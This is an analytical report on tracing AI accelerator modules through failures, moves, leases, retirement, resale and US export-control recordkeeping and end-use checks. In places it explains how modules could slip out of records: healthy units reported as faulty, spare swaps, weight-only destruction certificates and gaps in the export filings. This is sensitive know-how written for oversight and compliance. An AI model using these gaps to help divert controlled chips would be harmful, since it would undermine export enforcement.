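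At a failure rate of 2% a year, nearly 800 of the original 10,000 modules would be gone after four years, even if everyone was honest. If failures were independent, chance would make the yearly number vary by about 14 around an average of 200, so someone could report 20 healthy modules as faulty and the total of 220 wouldn't look unusual.

The number of modules away for repair is easier to check. *SAKURAONE* reports waits of days to weeks for replacement parts, and *SIGMA* (2025), a study of a cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, found that outside servicing was the main limit on repair time. If an operator returns 200 modules a year and each is away for three weeks on average, about 12 are away at any time. An operator that says 100 are with the supplier should be able to show an unusual batch of failures or a long delay.

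Many more accelerators are out of action at the site itself. In a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, *InfiniteHBD* (2025) found that an average of 3.83% of the eight-GPU servers were faulty at any given time, and the share exceeded 7.22% only 1% of the time. At that average rate, the example site would have 48 faulty servers containing 383 GPUs. If GPU faults are independent, as the paper assumes in its model, only about 49 of those GPUs are faulty themselves, and the rest share a server with a faulty GPU. An inspector who tried to run attestation on the whole site might therefore get no response from several hundred GPUs on an ordinary day.

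### Moves, leases and spares

When staff move a server within a building, they usually record the old and new rack positions on a ticket and leave the fixed-asset register unchanged. If nobody closes the ticket, the records may list the server in both positions or in neither. A campus can have many such moves, and Salpekar and colleagues note that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably occupies several buildings.

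When a server moves between sites, the company records a dispatch at one end and a receipt at the other. Until the receipt is recorded, the inventory system lists the server in a virtual location, often called "in transit". It can stay listed there for months if nobody follows up. Even if the truck took it somewhere else, the records still include its serial number and count it in the company's total.

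When a company sells servers to a sister company, the seller records a disposal in its asset register and the buyer records an addition in its own. The buyer also attaches a new asset tag, so only the manufacturer's serial number connects the two entries, and the invoice may list only "40 used servers". The sale could be an in-country transfer under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If the servers go abroad, there should also be a waybill and a customs declaration.

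Suppliers have some information about moves. NVIDIA requires customers to report when they move equipment covered by a support contract, because it needs the right address to deliver parts the next business day. The contracts are not transferable, and NVIDIA may end them when the equipment passes to another party. A smuggler can avoid reporting the move by going without support. Repair requests may reveal more, but only if the supplier compares the delivery address with the registered one. A replacement for a server registered in Malaysia shouldn't normally need to go to a warehouse in another country.

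The owner of leased servers may never visit the data center. The leasing company lists the servers in its contract, and the operator lists them in its asset database. Either may rely on the other to notice a loss. The two sets of records often stop matching when the lease ends. If the operator buys the servers, the leasing company closes its entries, and the operator may record the purchase as a single line.

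Lenders can also have a reason to keep their own lists. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk* reports that in October 2026 Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argued that the company's chips could serve as collateral for debt. A lender that accepts accelerators as collateral should record their serial numbers and periodically check that they are still there, because it loses money if the borrower secretly sells them. That incentive would make its list useful to an inspector.

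Spares are probably the easiest accelerators to lose track of. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) used two and a half years of error data from a system called Delta to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. For the example site, that would be 500 to 2,000 accelerators. Some of this capacity is in running servers. Lablup's cluster, for instance, had three spare servers for every 60 in training. The rest may be in boxes, sometimes in a supplier's or contractor's depot in another city. Stockrooms often track parts only by model and quantity, so the count would still be right if someone replaced a new module with a dead one in the same box.

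### Retirement

Old accelerators often stay in use. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed contracts that run into 2029 for its A100s, a model released in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. When an operator retires a server, it can reuse it elsewhere, sell it, take it apart or destroy it, but companies don't always decide in time. *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argued at a 2026 conference that operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before they first install it. Otherwise, valuable equipment can sit idle and may no longer be in the automatic inventory.

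Large operators handle a lot of retired equipment. Google says that millions of servers, components and other equipment from its data centers are reused or resold each year, including parts removed from old machines. It resold more than 2.1 million units in one year. Its data centers use metal detectors and video surveillance to prevent unauthorized removal of equipment, but these measures aren't meant to stop retired servers, whose removal is authorized.

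Accelerators can go missing from the records when a server is taken apart. Suppose the operator retires the example server, removes its eight accelerator modules and sends the empty case to a recycler. A clerk closes the server's entry in the asset database and attaches a receipt for one scrapped server. If the modules never had their own entries, the records look complete even though they omit eight working accelerators in a bin of recovered parts.

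### Data erasure and certificates of destruction

Retired equipment generates a lot of paperwork, most of it about data. The main US guidance is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. NIST defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The owner can clear the data with ordinary commands, purge it with methods that should prevent recovery even in a laboratory, or destroy the storage device.

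According to Blancco, which sells erasure software, the new revision distinguishes more clearly between verification, which confirms that the erasure process finished, and validation, which confirms that the data is gone. Blancco says the certificate should include the manufacturer, model, serial number, method and technique. A sample certificate from Oracle gives the server's chassis number, start and end times two minutes and 21 seconds apart, and a table with the model, serial number and erasure status of each component.

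An erasure certificate can show that a particular drive was at a particular place on a particular day. It doesn't show where the drive went next, because an erased drive can be sent anywhere. The certificate may not cover accelerators at all, so a drive worth a few hundred dollars may have better disposal records than the accelerators beside it. A security officer could reasonably decide that an unplugged accelerator needs no erasure, because its main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off and the small permanent memory on the board holds mainly firmware, identifiers and error counts.

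A certificate of destruction is a statement from the company hired to destroy the equipment. Its value as evidence depends mostly on how that company got the serial numbers. If workers scanned each module just before shredding it, the certificate is fairly good evidence that those modules were destroyed. If they copied the numbers from the customer's list, it doesn't show that the listed modules were the ones shredded. Some certificates give only a weight, such as 400 kilograms of circuit boards, which could have come from any old servers. Nobody can check a serial number after shredding, so a careful operator would have an outside witness watch the scan and the destruction and keep a video of both. Running attestation first on modules that still work would also show that the chips were genuine.

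References to standards on these certificates need careful reading, because some are only a company's description of its own work. All Green Recycling's *NIST SP 800-88 Rev. 2*, for example, describes the company's processes as "operationally aligned" with NIST's categories. The R2 and e-Stewards standards are stricter, because outside auditors certify recyclers against them. R2 comes from the nonprofit Sustainable Electronics Recycling International, and e-Stewards from the Basel Action Network, which campaigns against dumping toxic waste in poorer countries. Both require recyclers to control data and keep track of the companies that receive their material, which makes a certified recycler a better choice than an unknown scrap dealer. But the standards mainly address pollution, worker safety and data security, and both allow recyclers to resell working equipment, so a certified recycler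 could follow its standard and still sell accelerators to a buyer who later smuggles them.

### The resale market

Used accelerators are worth too much to treat as scrap. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of an online marketplace, lists the A100 at $9,490, the H100 at $25,860 and the B200 at $43,860. These are the marketplace's own figures and cover equipment in different conditions, so they only roughly indicate what a used unit would sell for. At the H100 price, the 20 healthy modules reported as faulty would be worth about $517,000. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported in September that B200s were selling for more than they had at launch a year earlier.

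The market also handles very large lots. In July, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. It had received requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). In October, a reseller listed 300 racks with 9,600 A100s on eBay, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The asking price was $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per A100, including the rest of the equipment.

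High prices in China give smugglers a reason to buy. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers there had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. If those servers hold eight GPUs each, that is about $10,250 per A100, or about $4,000 more than in the eBay listing. The comparison is rough because the servers may differ and asking prices may not match sale prices. On 9,600 units, the difference would be almost $39 million before the smuggler's costs.

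These prices also make some disposal records suspicious. An operator that destroys a working H100 gives up thousands of dollars, so it should have a good reason, such as a strict security policy. An inspector who finds certificates of destruction for hundreds of working accelerators should ask why the operator didn't sell them.

Even an honest sale can make accelerators hard to trace. The seller closes its asset entries, and its last record is an invoice to a broker, who may resell the equipment within days. An inspector can ask the broker who bought a particular module if the invoice lists module serial numbers, but if it lists only a quantity, such as 300 racks, the inspector first has to find out which modules were in them.

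## What records does US export law require?

US export law requires companies to keep records of controlled exports for at least five years and exporters to describe most shipments to the government, but no general rule requires anyone to record which individual accelerators are in a shipment. An invoice for "300 racks" with no serial numbers can therefore be an acceptable record, even though it may be useless for tracing a module. The law already tracks some other goods individually. Exporters of firearms must keep serial numbers, and exporters of used cars must file vehicle identification numbers.

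The main rules are in Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The terms below are as of August 2026. BIS amended Part 762 again in its November rule on remote access, so some details may have changed.

### Who must keep records, and which ones

Part 762 applies to anyone subject to US jurisdiction who takes part in a covered transaction, as a principal or as an agent such as a freight forwarder. It also applies to anyone, in the United States or abroad, who must keep records under another provision of the EAR. Covered transactions include exports from the United States and any known reexport, in-country transfer or diversion of the exported items. A catch-all category, "any other transactions subject to the EAR", covers accelerators shipped from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

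The required records include contracts, letters, notes, memoranda, account books and financial records. They also include records of negotiations, except for a preliminary inquiry that the seller turns down. This exception doesn't apply if a prudent exporter would have expected the proposed deal to lead to a violation. For example, a seller that refuses a request for 5,000 GPUs from a month-old trading company with no data center should probably keep the emails.

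The most important limit is that the duty covers only records a company has "made or obtained". If a packing list gives the serial numbers of modules 101 to 108, the seller must keep the packing list. If nobody wrote the numbers down, Part 762 does not require the seller to find them. By contrast, it does require the serial number, make, model and caliber for many firearms. It also exempts warranty certificates, except those issued to foreign addresses for the same kinds of firearm. The seller may therefore discard an accelerator's warranty certificate, even though it could well be the document that ties the accelerator to a customer.

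Part 762 contains one model for tracking goods after delivery. It applies to companies that ship to Libya under a specific license from the Treasury Department. For items that needed a BIS license for Libya in April 2004, these companies must record where the customer will use the items, who else may have temporary access, and when the items are used up, destroyed, reexported or returned. This record covers an item's whole life in the country, but even it has no field for a serial number. Part 762 has no equivalent for accelerators.

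A company must keep records in their original form or make copies that meet several conditions. The copying system must preserve the first image and record every later change, who made it and when. If the images are digital, the system must let users find all the records of a transaction by a party's name, a country or a document's reference number. It doesn't have to be searchable by serial number, so an official who asks a seller about a particular accelerator module may first need to find out which invoice covered it.

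BIS can ask anyone in the United States for the records they have to keep. If they refuse, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. People abroad who have a duty to keep records must also produce them on request, but Part 762 doesn't provide for subpoenas against them. BIS's leverage over them is mainly commercial, since it can cut off their future supplies by putting them on the Entity List, a list of parties to whom exports need a license.

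### When the five years begin

The retention period is five years from the latest of the export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion, and any other end to the transaction. A known reexport after the original export therefore restarts the five-year period.

| Date | Event | Seller keeps its records until |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2026 | The seller ships the server with modules 101 to 108 from California to Malaysia | March 2, 2031 |
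| June 15, 2029 | The Malaysian owner sends the server to a buyer in Thailand under a license, after asking the seller for its ECCN | June 15, 2034 |
| May 8, 2034 | A BIS agent asks the seller for the original invoice | BIS agrees in writing to its destruction |

Once any US agency has asked for a record, formally or informally, the company can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, however old the record is.

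The word "known" matters because, if the owner had never contacted the seller, the seller could have shredded its invoice in March 2031 while the server was still running in Thailand. A seller that stays in touch with its customers therefore has to keep records longer than one that doesn't. The EAR limits the advantage of having less contact by defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. But a seller with no reason for suspicion has no general duty to ask where the servers it sold are now.

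The five-year retention period is also short for hardware such as CoreWeave's A100s, which are under contract into 2029. If a seller exported an A100 in 2020 and knew of no later move, the retention period would normally have ended in 2025. A support contract might extend the period, because the transaction arguably doesn't end until the support does. A cautious seller would count the five years from the end of the support contract.

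The Census Bureau has a simpler rule, which CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* reproduces. All parties to an export, including the foreign buyer and the carrier, must keep the shipping documents for five years from the date of export. A later reexport doesn't restart this period, but a longer period applies if another agency requires one.

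### What the export filing contains

The government's own record of a shipment is the Electronic Export Information. *Electronic Export Information data elements*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists 28 mandatory fields, 16 that apply only to certain shipments and three optional ones. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Parties | Exporter, ultimate consignee and its type, agents, any intermediate consignee, whether buyer and seller are related |
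| Route | Address where the goods start, port and date of export, carrier, country of ultimate destination |
| Goods | Customs code, description, ECCN, quantity, unit of measure, weight, value, domestic or foreign origin |
| Authority | License or exemption code, license number, license value |
| References | Shipment and line numbers, booking or waybill number, customs entry number, container and seal numbers |
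| Special goods | Identification and title numbers of used vehicles, State Department data for military goods |

None of these fields records the serial number of an accelerator or server. The regulation uses the words "serial number" only once, to refer to the paperwork for removing goods from a foreign trade zone, an area that US customs treats separately. Container and seal numbers can help show that a box arrived unopened, but both are optional.

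The other fields may not show how many accelerators were shipped or where they will run. The customs code determines the unit of measure, so an exporter might correctly declare a server with eight accelerators as a quantity of one. The ultimate consignee is the end user if the exporter knows who the end user is and when they will receive the goods. Otherwise it can be a reseller with a warehouse. The exporter enters the consignee's address, which may be an office, and the filing has no separate field for the data center where the server will run.

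Exporters must also name the country of ultimate destination as far as they know it. Under the regulation, they should take special care with eight places that US goods often pass through on their way elsewhere, including Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are not among the eight, although BIS now treats all three as having a high risk of diversion.

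Officials can find many of the relevant shipments. According to BIS, exporters must file for any shipment that needs a license, whatever its value, and for most other shipments if the goods under a single customs code are worth more than $2,500. One H100 costs about ten times that threshold. For servers and other equipment with a ".z" classification, the exporter must put ".z" at the start of the description. Searching for ".z" would find consignments that contain advanced chips, but it couldn't distinguish one server from another.

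Exporters of used vehicles must identify each particular vehicle, whereas a company that exports a rack worth millions of dollars only has to describe the kind of goods. The vehicle exporter has to file the vehicle identification number, or a product number if there isn't one. A customs regulation in the eCFR also requires the exporter to present the vehicle at the port with documents that give the number, which lets an officer compare it with the number on the vehicle.

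BIS requires serial numbers in the filing for only some firearm exports, including many temporary exports and other licensed exports if the license requires them. It could presumably write a similar rule for accelerators, because the filing regulations let other agencies add data elements. Such a rule would still not cover racks shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### Licenses, transfers and replacement parts

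After delivery, the license is often the only document that imposes continuing duties. A license can limit who may use the accelerators, forbid their resale or require reports. The license holder must tell the other parties about the conditions that apply to them, and Part 762 lists acknowledgments of license conditions among the records to keep. A condition could require a list of serial numbers every six months, but outsiders usually can't find out whether any license includes one like that, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps information from license applications confidential.

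An in-country transfer normally involves no export filing. If a Malaysian owner sells a server to another company in Malaysia, the US government will have a record only if someone applies for a license or has another duty to report. The parties may have to keep the contract, but they don't send the government a copy.

A replacement module is a new export, even though the customer ends up with the same number of working modules. A supplier could ship a server to a Malaysian company without a license in March 2026 and then, after the November rule, need authorization to send it one replacement module in December. License Exception RPL, a standing permission that covers replacement parts and servicing without an individual license, is intended for such cases. BIS left it available for advanced chips in its October 2023 rules, within limits.

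Section 740.10 of the EAR sets the conditions for sending replacement parts. The original equipment must have left the United States lawfully or reached its owner through another lawful route. The supplier may replace parts only one for one, and the new parts may not improve the equipment's basic performance, so a B200 can't replace an H100. The customer must destroy the old part or return it promptly to the supplier.

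These conditions affect NVIDIA's repair services. A customer abroad that keeps a defective module for data security would have to destroy it, not just store it as "retained", if the replacement came under RPL. RPL also doesn't allow a customer to stockpile parts abroad for future repairs. A supplier can use RPL to replace an authorized spare used in a repair, so module 305 could ship under RPL to replace 231, but only if 231 had been stocked lawfully.

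The rule is less clear when one GPU fails and the supplier replaces a tray of eight. RPL allows subassemblies, such as circuit boards with components on them, but not major subsystems. A tray of eight accelerators could plausibly be either, so a supplier would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the exception.

The one-for-one condition doesn't require a record pairing the old module's serial number with the new one's. Section 740.10 requires detailed records for some repairs, including certification that the old equipment was destroyed or returned, but only for explosives detectors and related screening equipment. For accelerators, a supplier can show that it sent 20 modules and received 20 back, but an official would need the supplier's own return files to check that the returned modules were the ones replaced.

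### Hardware that someone exported unlawfully

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from buying, selling, moving, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. No license exception overrides this prohibition. It applies even to those who had no part in the smuggling, such as a technician who knowingly repairs a smuggled module or a data center that knowingly runs one.

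Suppose a repair shop in Shenzhen asks the supplier for help with module 107. According to the supplier's records, 107 went to Malaysia, and the supplier knows of no license for a move to China. If it repairs the module anyway, the supplier itself risks breaking the law. It should stop, investigate and consider telling BIS, which can permit further dealings with unlawfully exported goods.

A company that compares repair requests with its shipment records is more likely to find such cases, and each discovery limits what it can do next, so some companies may see a disadvantage in checking. But deliberately ignoring a serial number on a repair form is also risky, because BIS can treat willful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. A company that has both sets of records and chooses not to compare them is in the worst legal position.

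Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that BIS issued on May 13, 2025. One covered General Prohibition Ten and concerned advanced chips from China rather than smuggled American ones. BIS warned that using certain chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, could violate US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. On BIS's reading, a data center could break US law by using a chip that never passed through the United States.

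Another of the three documents, the industry guidance on diversion, gives sellers a list of red flags, which are facts that should make them ask more questions before shipping. Examples include a customer that never bought advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and a data center that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered. The guidance isn't binding, but ignoring an obvious red flag gives BIS evidence that the seller knew, or chose not to know, where the goods were going.

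Most of these red flags concern the sale, when the seller has the most influence over the customer. A seller that asks for the installation address and the site's power capacity can also compare the answers with later repair requests. If the owner said the site had room for 500 accelerators but has requested replacements for 700 different serial numbers, the seller should ask why.

### Special programs and newer rules

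Several programs and rules add their own terms on counting, reporting or access. Their legal status in early December 2026 varies.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User program, 2024 | Older than the diffusion rule; not mentioned in BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; mostly rescinded on November 19, 2026 |
| Licenses for Gulf companies, from 2025 | Terms unpublished; partly overtaken by the July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates |
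| H200-class exports to China, January 2026 | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force since November 19, 2026, while BIS takes comments |

A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship approved items to it without a separate license each time. BIS extended this program to data centers in 2024. Applicants had to give details of their customers and security and accept on-site reviews by US officials, and approved operators had to report to BIS. The program is probably the closest the EAR have come to routine supervision of foreign data centers, but it was voluntary, and an operator that wanted to conceal its activities was unlikely to apply.

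The diffusion rule would have gone much further by requiring licenses worldwide and limiting the total computing power that companies could send to most countries. For many countries, the limit was 790 million units of total processing performance over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Large cloud companies could have gotten a broader authorization if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any one other country. Regulators could have checked these limits with accurate totals for each site, and would have needed serial numbers only to make sure that nobody counted the same accelerators twice.

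Most of the diffusion rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, and the rest from January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, and in August 2026 Part 762 still listed license exceptions that the rule had created. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was also a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

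Exporters could easily misjudge what the pause covered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, dates from November 2023 and stayed in force throughout. The November 2026 rescission also leaves parts of the diffusion rule in place, including, according to Morrison Foerster, a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made accelerators under the EAR.

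The Gulf licenses are harder to assess because the Commerce Department didn't publish them. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said that both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The July 2026 rule may have weakened some of those requirements in the Emirates. Under section 750.7 of the EAR, a license's conditions no longer bind exporters and consignees once the same items can be sent without a license. The license-free access might come with its own reporting duties, but a duty to report inventory under an older license could have ended without any announcement.

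The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires the most detailed checks before shipment. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test every shipment there before it leaves. H200s made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, which creates an export filing that a direct shipment would avoid.

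The laboratory checks the chips' performance and may test only a representative sample. If it tests 50 chips out of 5,000, it doesn't need to record the serial numbers of the other 4,950. The rule doesn't require a full list of serial numbers, although this would be a good time to make one, because the whole shipment is in one country shortly before export and an independent expert is on hand.

The exporter's certifications mostly concern totals. The exporter must state how many units it has shipped to American customers. For the same product, it may send China and Macau at most half as much computing power as those customers received. If it has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it may send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must also describe the receiving site's physical security and list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.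 BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but the rule doesn't require the buyer to send an inventory after delivery.

The November rule covers more of what happens later. It exempts US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and the other four countries only if the exporter, reexporter or party making the transfer submits reports. BIS could therefore learn of shipments that have no export filing. How useful the reports are for tracing will depend on whether they identify individual racks and modules.

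The license requirement for later changes of use also applies to foreign owners and operators, even if they took no part in the original export. Sites that were already giving Chinese companies computing power above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster adds that the threshold applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers, which share work over a network. Two linked sites that each provide 7 million units of processing performance to Chinese customers would together exceed the threshold of 12 million.

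To show that it is below the threshold, an operator needs to know how much computing power each customer used and where each customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. These usage records could be complete even if the operator had lost track of half its modules. In March 2026, BIS also withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

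### What a data center has to keep

The EAR require very little of a US data center that never exports anything. Suppose an operator in Texas buys 10,000 H100s, runs them for four years and sells them to a broker in Ohio. The operator needs no license and makes no export filing. Lawyers could disagree about whether the catch-all in Part 762 covers the sale, because it is loosely worded and goods inside the United States are also subject to the EAR. Even on the broadest reading, the operator would only have to keep the records it had made or obtained, and would not have to create a list of serial numbers.

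The Texas operator still can't sell to a broker it knows plans to smuggle the accelerators, because General Prohibition Ten applies inside the United States too. It would also become an exporter if it sent a faulty module to a repair center in Mexico, and would then have to keep its records of that shipment, though this duty wouldn't extend to the other 9,999 modules.

A foreign operator's position depends on how it got its accelerators and what it has done since.

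| Foreign operator's situation | What it must keep |
|---|---|
| Bought and installed accelerators that needed no license | Shipping documents, if it was a party to the export from the United States; otherwise no clear general duty |
| Received them under a license | Whatever the license conditions require |
| Signed a statement about end use for a license application | The statement and related records |
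| Reexported or transferred them | Its records of that transaction, if Part 762 applies to it |

The last row raises a legal difficulty. BIS treats US-controlled accelerators as subject to the EAR wherever they are, but Part 762 applies only to people who are subject to US jurisdiction or who have a duty under another provision. A Malaysian company with no American owners or staff that resells a second-hand server might dispute that it falls into either group. BIS could respond by restricting the company's future purchases. Although this would be a serious penalty for a growing cloud provider, it would have little effect on a shell company that planned to close soon.

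Sellers can reduce this uncertainty with a contract that requires the buyer to keep a list of modules by serial number, record every replacement and provide the list on request for as long as it owns the hardware. The buyer would then have these duties regardless of what Part 762 covers. But the contract would bind only that buyer, and the next owner might never see it.

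## How do US officials check where exported goods ended up?

A contract can require a buyer to provide a list of its modules, but someone usually has to visit the site to verify the list. The US government's main tool for this is the end-use check, in which an official gathers documents about a particular export and visits the foreign company involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). That total covers all kinds of goods that BIS controls, not just chips.

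### Before the license and after the shipment

During a pre-license check, while BIS is considering a license application, an official tries to establish that the proposed customer is a real business that could plausibly use the goods. For accelerators, that might mean confirming that the data center exists and has enough power and cooling. During a post-shipment verification, after delivery, an official tries to confirm that the customer received the goods and is using them lawfully. According to BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, a post-shipment verification can also follow an export that needed no license.

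Only 54 of the checks in fiscal 2025 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 came after shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license check for every 565 applications. Most accelerator sales to Malaysian companies needed no license at the time, so there was no application to prompt a visit. The November 2026 rule changes this for Malaysia and the other four countries it singles out, and BIS could now visit a data center there before the first rack ships.

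Neither kind of check is enough by itself. A check before shipment can show that the customer has a suitable building, but there is no hardware to count yet, and the customer may still resell it after delivery. By the time officials check after shipment, the hardware may already be gone.

### A check from start to finish

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the process in detail. The audit covers goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, but the same procedure applies to exports generally.

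1. An export compliance specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky exports, chooses one and asks a supervisor to approve a check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, who is a BIS agent posted at a US embassy or consulate, then arranges the visit.
3. The officer visits the company, looks for the goods and collects evidence. Where BIS has no officer nearby, it can send a "Sentinel" team of agents from the United States.
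4. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist enters the results in BIS's case system within five days of the check, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
5. If the rating is bad, the specialist flags the company for closer scrutiny and may open the way to an investigation or a public listing.

Each check gets one of three ratings. *Favorable* means the company is using the goods in full compliance with the license and the rules. *Unfavorable* means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong place or held by someone else. *Unverified* means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or couldn't be found, or because nobody could establish what had happened to the goods.

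Suppose BIS decides to check the hypothetical shipment of modules 101 to 108. Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the license and its conditions, the export filing, a waybill, an invoice or purchase order, and, if possible, a description or photographs of the product. The specialist doesn't have to obtain any of these, and none has to include module serial numbers. If the invoice lists one server, an officer who finds one server with eight modules could reasonably rate the check favorable, even though other modules have replaced 107 and 108.

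An officer with a packing list that gave the eight numbers could compare them with the modules and find the swap. But the steps the inspector general describes don't include this comparison, so whether it happens probably depends on the officer and the paperwork. If the operator produced a return file that paired the missing modules with 231 and 232, the result could still be favorable. Without that file, the officer would have to rate the check unverified or unfavorable.

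### How BIS chooses its targets

BIS publishes targeting priorities for its staff each year, but most of the eight specialists the auditors interviewed did not mention using them, and one was unfamiliar with them. One specialist looked for exports from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None did a formal risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". Their systems can't combine several sources of data or flag suspicious patterns.

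A search of US shipping records would also miss any rack shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. License applications and the reports that the November rule requires should cover some of these shipments, if someone adds them to the data that specialists search.

The results of past checks are also hard to reuse. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that the case system lacked supporting records for 111. Specialists later produced documents for 79, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Missing records would be a serious problem at a data center, where the most useful comparison is often with the previous visit. An officer returning after two years might have no photographs or invoices showing which servers a colleague had seen.

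BIS accepted four of the inspector general's six recommendations, including written procedures and central storage of documents. It rejected a proposal to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying a numerical target would encourage officers to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for the number of checks in its annual performance plan. Both have a point, since a quick look at a rack would count toward a target as much as a thorough comparison of serial numbers.

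### Getting permission to visit

A US officer has no right to enter a building in another country, so a check depends on the host government and the company. In China, BIS arranges its visits through the Ministry of Commerce. Other governments may require only notice, or may send their own officials along. Arranging a visit takes time, which a dishonest operator can use to prepare, for instance by setting out dummy servers, as US prosecutors allege happened in one smuggling case.

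In October 2022, BIS announced a policy to discourage host governments from refusing checks. If a government blocks a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS can start to add the company to the Unverified List. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS can start to move the company to the Entity List. The policy gives the company a reason to lobby its government to allow the visit, though it seems harsh to penalize a company for its government's decision.

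Checks in China and Hong Kong became more frequent. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) counts 62 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The policy probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during fiscal 2023, so it is hard to say how much.

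Over five years, BIS approved 642 of these verifications, or about one for every 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS fairly objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk. A more useful figure would be the share of advanced chip and server shipments that BIS checked, which it should be able to estimate from the classification codes in export filings.

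The inspector general also found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had approved were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. The exports involved were worth $1.75 million in total, about the resale price of 40 B200s. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. The case system has no reminders for overdue checks, so supervisors had to look through entries one by one, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS disputed the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that checks are only one part of enforcement, but it agreed to monitor them better.

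### What happens after a failed check

BIS keeps an internal Watch List of companies whose license applications deserve extra scrutiny. A specialist should add a company to it after any unfavorable or unverified result. An unfavorable result should also prompt an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that can become a criminal or administrative case.

The public Unverified List names foreign companies that BIS couldn't confirm as legitimate and reliable through an end-use check. Exporters can't use license exceptions to supply a listed company. For goods that need no license, they must first get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with future checks. A listed data center therefore couldn't receive replacement modules under License Exception RPL, so each failed accelerator could require a license application. A genuine operator has a strong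 reason to let the officer in, since BIS can remove a company from the list after verifying it.

The Entity List is more severe, because BIS often presumes that it will refuse a license to supply a listed company. An interagency committee decides which companies to list, based on evidence that they have acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. A blocked check or evidence of diversion can lead to a listing.

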